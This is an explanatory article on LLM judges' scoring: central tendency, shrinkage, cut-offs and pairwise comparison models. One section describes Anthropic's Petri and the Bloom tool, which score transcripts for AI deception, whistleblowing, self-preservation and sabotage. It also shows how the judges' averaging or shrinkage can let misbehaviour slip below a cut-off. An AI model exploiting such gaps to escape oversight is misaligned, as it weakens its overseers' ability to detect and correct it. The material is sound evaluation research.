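Probability-weighted means, random-number calibration and contrastive decoding all need token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open model can read them in full, but access to them varies among commercial models, so developers have to check each one. *MORABLES* (2025) reports that OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and the reasoning model o3-mini offered nothing similar. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports a maximum of five tokens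 for ChatGPT. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) used the top 20 from the later Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A list of twenty tokens is usually enough for a five-point scale. If a score is missing from the list, the program has to assume a probability for it. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* uses 0.00001. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* uses the smallest probability on the list, which slightly overstates the judge's uncertainty. On a scale of 0 to 100, the list leaves out at least 81 of the 101 scores. Adding up the returned probabilities shows how much probability is missing, which may be very little if the scores bunch strongly. Some models also split 85 into the tokens 8 and 5, so reading the full distribution takes more than one step.

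If the judge reasons first, the program must also find the right token, since the explanation may contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts". *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* uses the first digit after "Score:". If that fails, it searches near the words "score" or "rating", and if that also fails, it takes the last valid digit in the reply. A manual check of 300 replies found no mistakes. However, finding the right token doesn't restore the information that the reasoning removed from the distribution.

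Without access to token probabilities, a developer can still use a somewhat finer scale, repeated sampling and reversed scales. Repeated sampling suits judges that reason before scoring, because each run produces a new explanation and captures uncertainty that the final token doesn't show. A developer who already takes ten samples can use the reversed scale for five of them without adding any runs.

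## Why scores drift toward the middle

Suppose an experienced letting agent gives one lease summary 5 out of 5 and another 1, while an LLM judge gives them 4 and 2. The judge ranks the summaries correctly but makes them look closer in quality than they are. This is central tendency, which raises low scores and lowers high ones toward the middle of the scale.

A crowd of middling scores doesn't prove that a grader has this bias. It can have four causes, which leave different traces:

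| Cause | What the grader does | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extremes | Saves 1 and 5 for cases that almost never come up | Too many 2s and 4s |
| Midpoint responding | Gives a 3 when in doubt or in a hurry | Too many 3s, even for very good and very bad outputs |
| Shrinkage | Hedges toward the usual quality because the evidence is weak | A pull that grows with distance from the average and with the grader's uncertainty |
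| Average outputs | Scores them correctly | An independent standard also puts them in the middle |

Survey respondents are known to avoid extreme answers. *Zero party data between hype and hope*, a paper on customer data, points out that people tick "agree" more readily than "strongly agree".

Leniency is a separate problem, because it raises scores without bringing those of good and bad outputs closer together. LLM judges often give scores in the upper part of a scale rather than the middle, as GPT-5-mini did when it gave full marks to most of its own answers. These high scores may or may not be a sign of leniency.

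### How an unsure grader shrinks scores

For a grader who is unsure, pulling scores toward the average can be the most accurate policy. Suppose an output has true quality $t$, and the grader's impression of it, $x$, equals $t$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma_e^2$. Across all outputs, quality has a mean of $\mu$ and a variance of $\sigma_t^2$. The grader reports a weighted average of the evidence and the mean:

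$$s = w\,x + (1-w)\,\mu$$

The score then misses the true quality by $w(x-t) - (1-w)(t-\mu)$. Because the random error is unrelated to quality, the average squared miss is

$$w^2\sigma_e^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_t^2$$

which is smallest when

$$w = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

This weight is the reliability of the grader's impressions. A perfectly reliable grader has a weight of 1 and reports each impression unchanged, while a grader with no information has a weight of 0 and gives every output the average score.

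On a 0-to-5 scale on which all six scores are equally common, quality has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.92. If the error variance is 1, the weight is 2.92/3.92, or about 0.745. Outputs with a true quality of 5 then get an average score of

$$0.745 \times 5 + 0.255 \times 2.5 = 4.4$$

and those with a true quality of 0 get an average of 0.6. Rounded to whole numbers, these become 4 and 1. Individual scores vary, and about 43% of the true fives still get a 5. In return for these errors at the ends, the average squared error before rounding falls from 1 to 0.745.

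*Bayesian Accounts of the Central Tendency of Judgment* (Mamassian, 2015) traces this pattern to Karl von Vierordt, who reported in 1868 that people overestimate the short time intervals in a series and underestimate the long ones. If shrinkage causes this, the pull toward the middle should be stronger when people are less sure. *Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment* (Xiang, Graeber and colleagues, 2021) found that confidence strongly predicted the size of the effect, including when the researchers changed the amount of noise in what people perceived. The paper adds that other explanations could also fit its results.

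*Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*, a study of how people hear repeated speech, summarises a similar argument that Igor Douven made about questionnaires in 2018. An extreme answer requires strong evidence, so someone with an ambiguous item or little confidence in their own judgement can reasonably choose a middling one. That answer is informative because it expresses a moderate amount of evidence. On this view, a grader who gives a 4 to a summary that is probably a 5 but might be a 3 is being reasonable rather than timid.

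An LLM judge's scores can move toward the middle even if the judge doesn't avoid the ends of the scale. This happens when evaluators use the probability-weighted mean of its possible scores instead of its most likely score. On a scale of 1 to 5, any probability assigned to other scores pulls the mean below 5 when 5 is most likely, and above 1 when 1 is most likely.

Scores drift toward the quality the grader expects, which need not be the middle of the scale. If the grader in the example above expected an average of 4 instead of 2.5 and kept the same weight, a true 1 would get about 1.8 and a true 5 about 4.7. The scores would cluster in the upper part of the scale and make the grader look lenient, but a lenient grader would not score the best outputs below their true quality.

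### When the middle means "don't know"

A 3 out of 5 can mean that a summary is mediocre or that the grader couldn't tell how good it was. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, a paper on careless answering in online questionnaires, classes a habit of choosing the midpoint as a response style, which is a tendency to answer a certain way regardless of the question's content. This habit arises on scales with an odd number of points, because scales with an even number have no midpoint.

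In survey experiments that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported in 1981, many more people chose a middle option when it was offered, but the balance between the two sides hardly changed among everyone else. In a study published in 2014, Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith followed up with people who had chosen the midpoint and found that most had no opinion.

A separate "don't know" option keeps such answers out of the average. But in 2002, Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed several experiments with a no-opinion option and found that it didn't improve the quality of the remaining answers. It seemed to attract some people who could have answered with a little more effort.

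When a scale has no midpoint, people without an opinion have to pick a side, and *Zero party data between hype and hope* warns that their choice may not reflect what they think. On longer scales, it probably matters little whether the number of points is odd or even. Preston and Colman's ten-point scale has no exact middle, yet it performed about as well as their nine- and eleven-point scales.

Grading differs from an opinion survey because an output has a quality even if the grader can't determine it. Suppose a judge reads 100 lease summaries, gives 80 of them an average of 4.5, and can't check the other 20 because part of the lease is missing. If it gives those 20 a 3, the system's average drops to 4.2, so the score partly reflects how easy the summaries were to check. Leaving them out keeps the average at 4.5 but could overrate a system whose worst summaries are the hardest to check. A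 separate "cannot assess" label lets the developer report the average and the number of unchecked cases, and send those cases to a person.

### GPT-5 and the clock drawings

The most direct test of central tendency in LLM judges uses the Clock Drawing Test, in which a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a trained rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four LLM judges score 597 drawings from a large American study of older people. They also trained several image models on other drawings from the same study, and the strongest, ViT-Ordinal, serves as the comparison here.

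The design rules out two of the four causes of scores clustering in the middle. The researchers picked 100 drawings for each score except 0, which had only 97 available, so the drawings weren't mostly average. The scale also used whole numbers from 0 to 5, so it had no midpoint for an unsure judge to choose.

GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that the human rater scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that the rater scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly, and Gemini gave a 5 to only 3 of the drawings that the rater scored 5. GPT-5 also showed the pattern on 386 drawings from a separate group of patients in Thailand.

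Errors at the end of a scale can only go inward, so these counts are weaker evidence of central tendency than they look. A judge that misreads a true 5 has to give it something lower. If a judge's impressions had an error variance of 1 and it reported the nearest available score, with no pull toward the middle, its true fives would still average 4.6. A line through its average scores would rise by only 0.88 points for each point of true quality.

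Errors in the human scores have a similar effect. Some of the drawings rated 5 deserved a 4 but had a generous rater, so even a perfect judge would give this group an average score below 5.

ViT-Ordinal is a fairer benchmark than a perfect slope of 1 because it is subject to the same endpoints and the same human scores. GPT-5's slope was 0.049 lower than ViT-Ordinal's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096), a statistically significant but small difference. Zhang and colleagues also report that GPT-5 moved the scores of 34.0% of the drawings toward the centre, compared with 25.6% for ViT-Ordinal. However, the published error figures imply that GPT-5 gave the wrong score to about 57% of the drawings and ViT-Ordinal to about 42%, so roughly 60% of each model's errors were toward the centre.

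#### Avoidance, shrinkage or different standards

The LLM judges mainly overused the scores 1 and 4, which looks more like avoidance of the extremes than shrinkage. In the example with an error variance of 1, a shrinking grader uses 2 and 3 most often, giving each to about 22% of outputs, compared with 19% each for 1 and 4 and 9% each for 0 and 5.

GPT-5's scores at the bottom of the scale fit avoidance quite well. It gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings whose true score was 0 but to only 2% of those whose true score was 1, so it could distinguish the two groups but gave 0 too rarely. The rubric's wording is one possible reason, because the prompt told the model that it was looking at a clock drawing, which may have made a few stray marks easier to recognise as a clock.

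At the top of the scale, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the 100 true fours and 22 of the 100 true fives. These rates are equal within the margin of error, which suggests that GPT-5 couldn't detect what led human raters to give a 5 rather than a 4. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that the model can give top marks but withholds them when they are deserved. A general reluctance to give a 5 would lower both rates, but the rate should still be higher for true fives. In the shrinkage example, the grader gives a 5 to 43% of true fives and 12% of true fours.

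The researchers then varied GPT-5's prompt. In one version they added 30 scored drawings, five for each score. In another they removed the medical terms and asked the model to assess image quality.

| Prompt | Average error in points | Within one point | True zeros scored 0 | True fives scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric only | 0.67 | 92% | 35% | 22% |
| Rubric with 30 scored drawings | 0.56 | 94% | 41% | 52% |
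| Rubric without medical terms | 0.82 | 87% | 37% | 5% |

The examples helped a great deal at the top of the scale, perhaps because they showed the model what the raters expected of a 5. At the bottom, they corrected the scores of only about six more drawings, which could be chance. Removing the medical terms, to test whether they made the model cautious, made the scores worse.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency is intrinsic to current models, not caused by the prompt. That seems too strong for the top of the scale, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 52% depending on the prompt. They also suggest that alignment training may have passed on people's dislike of extreme ratings. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that training, which they did not do.

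The errors toward the middle matter less for screening than you might expect from the counts. The study treats a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so moving a drawing from 0 to 1 or from 5 to 4 doesn't change the result. GPT-5 flagged 88% of the drawings with a true score of 3 or below and cleared 81% of the rest, close to ViT-Ordinal's 91% and 85%. Gemini flagged 99% but cleared only 28%, so it must have lowered many 4s by at least one point or 5s by at least two, which moved them across the cut-off.

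### What a cut-off does to shrunken scores

Safety evaluations often count the outputs that reach a cut-off, as PersistBench does with scores of 3 or more out of 5. Suppose a judge scores transcripts from 1 (harmless) to 10 (severe), and its scores shrink toward 5.5 with a slope of 0.75:

$$s = 5.5 + 0.75\,(t - 5.5)$$

With a cut-off of 7, a transcript counts only if its true score is at least

$$5.5 + \frac{7 - 5.5}{0.75} = 7.5$$

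Transcripts with true scores between 7 and 7.5 are no longer counted, even though the order of the transcripts hasn't changed. A reviewer who reads the 20 highest-scoring transcripts would still read the same 20.

Rounding can hide this drift. A true 7 becomes 6.6, which rounds back to 7 if the judge can only give whole numbers. But a true 9 becomes 8.1 and misses a cut-off of 9, because the pull is stronger further from the centre. A judge given mostly harmless transcripts may also shrink its scores toward a much lower number. If that number is 3 and the slope is the same, only transcripts with a true score of about 8.3 or more reach a cut-off of 7 before rounding.

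Removing the shrinkage can produce the opposite error, overstating how many transcripts are severe. Suppose true severity follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so that 6.7% of transcripts truly reach 7. If the judge's impressions have an error variance of 1, they are more spread out than the true scores, and 9.0% of them reach 7. Shrinking them toward the mean, with a weight of 0.8 on each impression, gives the most accurate scores for individual transcripts, but only 4.7% of those scores reach 7.

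### How Petri and Bloom score transcripts

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for finding misbehaviour in AI models. An auditor model stages a conversation with the model under test, and an LLM judge scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The original version scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic's charts convert these scores to a scale of 0 to 1 and average them over all test scenarios. Many scenarios don't try to provoke the behaviour being scored, so Anthropic warns that the averages are mainly useful for comparing models. Uniform shrinkage toward the middle does little harm to these comparisons, because it narrows all the differences between models in the same proportion.

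The release does use a cut-off in its study of whistleblowing, where a model reports apparent wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10, which excludes borderline cases but makes the count very sensitive to how readily the judge gives those scores.

Judges differ widely in how much their scores drift toward the middle. Anthropic advises against using o4-mini alone because it tends to give either a 1 or a 10, the opposite of central tendency, and gives worrying transcripts lower scores than other judges do. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice in preliminary tests, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic recommends checking the judge against a small set of transcripts that people have reviewed, but the release gives no figure for its agreement with people.

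Averaging can produce middling scores even when no judge gave one. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses three judges from different companies, and if two of them scored a transcript 1 and 10, their average would be 5.5. Petri also averages scores across repeated runs of a scenario by default, according to *Interpreting Results* by Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops Petri. If a model behaves badly in one run out of three and the scores are 10, 2 and 2, the average is 4.7. A cut-off of 7 would then miss the scenario, so developers should apply the cut-off to each run before averaging.

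*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. It generates many scenarios for that behaviour, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at or above a cut-off of 7. The researchers tested 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage, with three sets of 100 transcripts for each combination of model and behaviour.

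Gupta and colleagues hand-scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours and had 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge in their main results, had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, so other models might do better with instructions refined for them.

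A rank correlation can't reveal shrinkage, because shrinkage doesn't change the order of the scores. A more useful test sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10), so that the high group matches the cut-off. Opus and the human graders agreed most consistently on the low and high groups. The researchers then read the few transcripts that one side scored low and the other high, and found no systematic error. But a judge that shrinks its scores would turn 7s and 8s into 5s and 6s, and rarely into low scores. The shrinkage would therefore show up mainly in transcripts that people scored high and the judge scored medium.

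Bloom also passed a test that doesn't depend on human scores. The researchers instructed models to show ten unusual behaviours and compared them with the same models without the instructions. The elicitation rate clearly separated the two versions for nine behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model already showed the behaviour about as often. This is good evidence that the rate picks up large differences, but not that a reported rate of 10% is accurate or that the judge would detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

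### Checking for the pull

The simplest check is to compare the judge's scores with human scores separately at each level of the scale. The average error can be close to zero when the judge overrates bad outputs and underrates good ones by the same amount. The share of scores within one point of the human score can also be misleading, since GPT-5 matched ViT-Ordinal on that measure despite its errors at both ends of the scale.

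The slope of the judge's scores against the human scores summarizes the comparison in one number, but leniency can lower the slope just as drift toward the middle does. Suppose a judge scores every output one point above the human score on a 1-to-5 scale, except that a 5 stays a 5. Outputs with human scores of 1 to 5 then get 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the slope is 0.8. The error at each level reveals the leniency, because the judge overrates four of the five groups and underrates none.

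Noise in the human scores also lowers the slope. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.9, even a perfect judge will have a slope of 0.9. Averaging the scores of several human graders for each output reduces this effect. Researchers can also have a separate person score the same outputs and use that person's slope as the benchmark, much as the clock study used a trained model.

A developer can distinguish shrinkage from avoidance of the extremes by grouping outputs according to the judge's confidence, measured from its token probabilities or the spread of repeated scores. Shrinkage should be stronger when confidence is low, while a general avoidance of the extremes will appear even when confidence is high.

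### Correcting it

The easiest remedy is to describe the scores better. The top and bottom scores should describe outputs that actually occur, since a judge has no reason to give a 10 if it means "the worst behaviour imaginable". The score at the cut-off also needs a description, so a developer who counts transcripts scoring 7 or more should say what separates a 6 from a 7. Some example dimensions in the Petri documentation from safety-research, the group that originally hosted Petri's code, define only the scores 1 and 10.

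Descriptions may not be enough, since the clock rubric described all six scores. Scored examples helped in that case, but mostly at the top of the scale. Each example can also shift other scores, so the developer should compare the judge's scores with human scores again after adding examples. Forcing a judge to give each score a fixed number of times, as some employers have done with staff ratings, would put outputs at the ends of the scale whether or not they belonged there.

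Developers can also recalibrate the scores afterwards. If people have scored a sample of the outputs, a simple way is to replace each of the judge's scores with the average human score for the outputs given that score. Zhang and colleagues suggested recalibration for clock drawings but did not test it. Recalibration can't separate outputs that the judge scored the same. GPT-5 gave a 1 to most of the true zeros, and recalibration would move all its 1s by the same amount, including those that were right. The replacement scores are also averages, so they too are pulled toward the middle and will tend to understate how many outputs reach a high cut-off.

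A statistical model of the grader is a more elaborate option. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, point out that average ratings can keep items in the right order but distort the distances between them. They recommend models that treat each rating as an underlying continuous judgement cut into categories. In one common version, the probability that a grader gives an item a score of $k$ or lower is

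$$P(Y \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - q)$$

where $q$ is the item's underlying quality, $\tau_k$ is the boundary between scores $k$ and $k+1$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A grader who avoids extremes has outer boundaries that lie unusually far out. With separate boundaries for each grader, the model can allow for this habit when it estimates quality.

If only the rate above a cut-off matters, there is no need to correct individual scores. The developer can use the labelled sample to estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it catches, and its specificity, which is the share of other outputs it correctly leaves out. A standard correction from epidemiology then gives

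$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{reported rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.81 on the clock drawings. If it flagged 30% of a clinic's drawings, the estimated true rate would be (0.30 + 0.81 − 1)/(0.88 + 0.81 − 1), or 16%. A clinic would have to measure sensitivity and specificity on its own patients, because the study used equal numbers of drawings at each score and a clinic probably sees far more good ones.

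These figures are hard to estimate when the behaviour is rare. If a labelled sample contains only ten true cases and the judge catches eight, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 44% to 97%. Labelling more transcripts at random is slow because most will be harmless. It is more efficient to label extra transcripts with scores near or above the cut-off and then weight the results to match the full set. The sample must still include some low-scoring transcripts, or the developer won't find the severe cases that the judge missed.

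## Turning pairwise choices into scores

Pairwise comparison avoids several problems of numerical scales. Graders only say which of two outputs is better, so they can't withhold the top score in case a better output comes along, or choose a middle score when unsure. But developers still have to turn these choices into a score for each system, which requires a model of how graders choose.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the classic model in 1927. Each time a grader reads an output, their impression equals its true quality plus a normally distributed random error, and they pick the output that made the better impression. If A and B have true qualities $a$ and $b$, then

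$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{a-b}{\sigma_o}\right)$$

where $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation of the error in the difference between the two impressions, and $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, uses a logistic curve instead:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. After rescaling, the two curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere, so the choice between them rarely matters. Bradley-Terry is more common because it is easier to fit.

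### Fitting three systems

Suppose graders compare three systems, with 100 comparisons for each pair:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | – | 60 | 75 | 135 |
| System B | 40 | – | 60 | 100 |
| System C | 25 | 40 | – | 65 |

The best-fitting scores are those for which each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. For A, this means

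$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-(a-b)}} + \frac{100}{1+e^{-(a-c)}} = 135$$

B won exactly half its comparisons, so here its score lies midway between those of A and C. We can set $b$ to 0, $a$ to $d$ and $c$ to $-d$, then look for the $d$ that best fits the results. A value of 0.4 gives A 128.9 expected wins, and 0.6 gives 141.4. The best fit is 0.49, which predicts 62 wins for A over B and 73 over C. The 95% interval for the gap between A and B runs from about 0.16 to 0.83, so the size of the gap is still quite uncertain after 300 comparisons.

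Scores of 5.49, 5 and 4.51 would fit equally well, because the model uses only the differences. Analysts usually make the scores average zero or fix one system at a chosen value. Many leaderboards also multiply the scores by about 174 to get Elo points, a unit from chess, so the gap of 0.49 becomes 86 points. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, note that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 about 76%. The original Elo method updates the ratings after every comparison, so the result depends on the order of the comparisons. Braun and Forell reduce this problem by repeating the calculation with the comparisons in different orders.

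When every pair meets equally often, the Bradley-Terry scores depend only on each system's total wins, as Hamilton and Tawn (2024) explain in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. If A had beaten B 70 times and C 65 times, and B had beaten C 70 times, the totals and the scores would be the same as before. But the scores wouldn't show that A did better against B, the second-best system, than against C, the worst, so it is worth comparing the wins predicted from the scores with the actual ones.

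A system that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always fits the results slightly better. One common correction moves each win count slightly toward the middle, so that 10 wins out of 10 count as 9.7. Against average opponents, that gives a score of ln(9.7/0.3), or about 3.5.

### Ties

The simplest way to handle a tie is to give each side half a win. A fuller model, which Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, gives ties their own probability:

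$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{(a-b)/2} + e^{-(a-b)/2} + \nu}$$

The data determine $\nu$, which describes how readily graders declare ties. If $\nu$ is 0.5, graders declare a tie 20% of the time when two outputs are equally good and 6% of the time when their scores are 4 points apart.

LLM judges rarely declare ties even when they should. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), four open models judged pairs that were equal by design and chose the tie option in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases. A low tie rate is therefore poor evidence that two systems differ.

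Some evaluations create ties by requiring several judges to agree. In one version of Braun and Forell's method, A wins only if at least 90% of the judges prefer it. With five judges, a 4–1 split counts as a draw, even though it is some evidence that A is better. Their alternative keeps that evidence by counting each judge's choice separately.

### What a rating and a comparison tell us

Suppose system A's answers are on average 0.2 points better than B's on a five-point scale. Graders' personal offsets (their leniency or severity) have a standard deviation of 0.8, and the random error in each judgement has a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. If each observation has a variance of $V$ and an expected value $\delta$ away from "no difference", the number of observations needed is

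$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,V}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

If different graders rate the two answers in each pair, both ratings contain an offset and a random error. The variance of their difference is 2 × (0.8² + 0.5²) = 1.78, and the developer needs

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 1.78}{0.2^2} \approx 350 \text{ pairs of ratings}$$

If the same grader rates both answers, the offset cancels. Only the random errors remain, with a variance of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and the number falls to

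$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.5}{0.2^2} \approx 98 \text{ pairs of ratings}$$

In a comparison, the same grader forms both impressions, so the offset cancels again. The error in the difference has a standard deviation of √0.5 = 0.71, and the grader prefers A with probability Φ(0.2/0.71) = 0.6114. Each choice is a win or a loss, with a variance of 0.6114 × 0.3886 = 0.2376, and the expected result is 0.1114 above an even split. This gives

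$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.2376}{0.1114^2} \approx 150 \text{ comparisons}$$

(A slightly stricter formula, which uses the variance of an even split for the significance test, gives 156.)

The developer needs more comparisons than same-grader pairs because a comparison doesn't record whether A was slightly better or much better. The 98 pairs require 196 ratings, while the 150 comparisons require only 150 choices. But graders have to read 300 answers for the comparisons and only 196 for the ratings, so rating could well be faster when transcripts are long.

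Comparison helps most clearly when many people share the grading and each sees only a few outputs. Ratings from a single LLM judge already have most of this benefit. Comparisons could still be better if seeing the answers side by side makes the judgement more precise. Reducing the random error per answer from 0.5 to 0.4 would cut the number of comparisons needed from 150 to about 95.

Pairwise choices lose more information when the gap between systems is large. With the original error of 0.5, a system that is 2 points better has a 79% chance of winning all 100 of its comparisons, and one that is 3 points better is almost certain to win them all. The choices would usually look the same in both cases, but a few ratings from one grader would easily distinguish a 2-point gap from a 3-point gap.

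All three sample sizes assume that A's advantage is the same on every prompt. In practice it varies, which raises all of them.

### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) argue in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people's ratings don't always contain as much information as their comparisons. Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher, but someone who compares two things directly may not estimate each one separately and then subtract. A direct comparison can therefore contain less error than one derived from ratings.

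They tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two. They then converted the numbers into choices by comparing consecutive answers. The table gives the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the paper.

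| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
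| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing gave fewer errors on six of the seven tasks, but most of the differences are small. With about 50 workers per format, only the differences for circles and piano notes look clearly larger than chance would produce. Taglines and search results had no correct answers, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed. These two tasks are the most like grading chatbot answers, and comparing had little or no advantage on them. Part of the time saved may also be an artefact, since workers who saw the questions in pairs probably gave fewer answers.

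#### The condition on noise

Lower error per judgement isn't enough to make comparison the better format, because each choice also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which format gives more accurate final scores for $d$ items after $n$ judgements. For each format they considered the best possible method of estimation and the least favourable set of true qualities. If scores have a random error with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the average squared error per item is

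$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}$$

For comparisons under Thurstone's model, they could only show that it lies between two limits:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

Here $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,(1-\Phi(2B/\sigma_o))$, and $B$ is the furthest that any item's quality can be from the average. Both formats improve at the same rate as judgements accumulate, because $d/n$ appears in every expression. The choice between them therefore depends only on the noise in each format and the spread of quality. Comparing is certain to be better if $(5/\kappa^2)\,\sigma_o^2 < \sigma_c^2$, and scoring is if $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2 > \sigma_c^2$.

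These limits are too far apart to settle most real cases. The largest possible $\kappa$ is 1/4, so $5/\kappa^2$ is at least 80. The result guarantees that comparing is better only when a score has at least about nine times as much noise as a comparison, and that scoring is better only when a score has less than about 1.4% as much. The later version of the paper leaves the exact boundary for future work.

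Ordinary large-sample statistics give a more useful boundary when there are many items of similar quality. Comparing is then better if

$$\sigma_o^2 < \frac{4}{\pi}\,\sigma_c^2 \approx 1.27\,\sigma_c^2$$

In the earlier example, $\sigma_o^2$ is 0.5. If a different grader gives each score, $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.89 and the boundary is 1.27 × 0.89 = 1.13. Comparing is better because 0.5 is below this boundary. If one grader gives all the scores, $\sigma_c^2$ is 0.25 and the boundary falls to 0.32, so scoring is better. Scoring does better here than in the two-system example because each rating helps to place an item relative to all the others, while a comparison directly involves only two items.

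Shah and colleagues also estimated final values from random groups of five workers per format on three tasks. Comparisons gave better rankings on all three and more accurate values for distances and piano notes, while scores gave slightly more accurate values for spelling mistakes (a squared error of 0.350 against 0.358). The result for distances is doubtful. Rankings from scores had a Kendall correlation of only 0.085 with the truth, and the later version of the paper repeats this figure even though it revises the workers' error rate when scoring from 46% to 20%. If five people each put 80% of pairs in the right order, their combined ranking should have a much higher correlation than 0.085.

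They advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise in each before choosing, and this advice holds up regardless of that result.

### Which pairs to compare

A set of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 190 for 20 systems and 4,950 for 100. Judging each pair in both orders to cancel position bias doubles the number of comparisons. If 20 systems each answer 500 prompts, this requires 190,000 comparisons, while rating each response once requires 10,000 ratings.

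The model can estimate the gap between two systems that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of comparisons connects them. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* shows how much the accuracy of the estimates depends on which pairs are compared. Comparing each item only with its neighbours in a line works poorly, because the gap between the two ends is the sum of many uncertain gaps. Comparing every item with a few well-spread partners works about as well as comparing all pairs. Comparing every item with one central item is worse only by a constant factor, which is about two when the items are close in quality.

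In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. Since each comparison involves two items, 100 essays would need 500 comparisons.

#### The dispute over adaptive pairing

A comparison is most informative when both items are equally likely to win. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first item wins. An even match gives nearly three times as much information as one where the stronger item has a 90% chance of winning. Adaptive schemes therefore use early results to pair items that seem similar in quality.

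Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, proposed using adaptive pairwise comparisons to mark school work. Supporters reported very high reliability, often higher than that of conventional marking. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) then showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data.

To see how, imagine a set of equally good essays and judges who toss a coin. Some essays win their first four comparisons by luck. The scheme then pairs them with one another instead of with the early losers, so few later results can correct the mistake. The fitted scores become too spread out, and the usual reliability statistic takes the extra spread for real differences in quality:

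$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of fitted scores} - \text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of fitted scores}}$$

If the average squared standard error is 0.4 and the scores should have a variance of 2, reliability is 0.80. If adaptive pairing inflates the variance to 4 without changing the standard errors, the formula gives 0.90.

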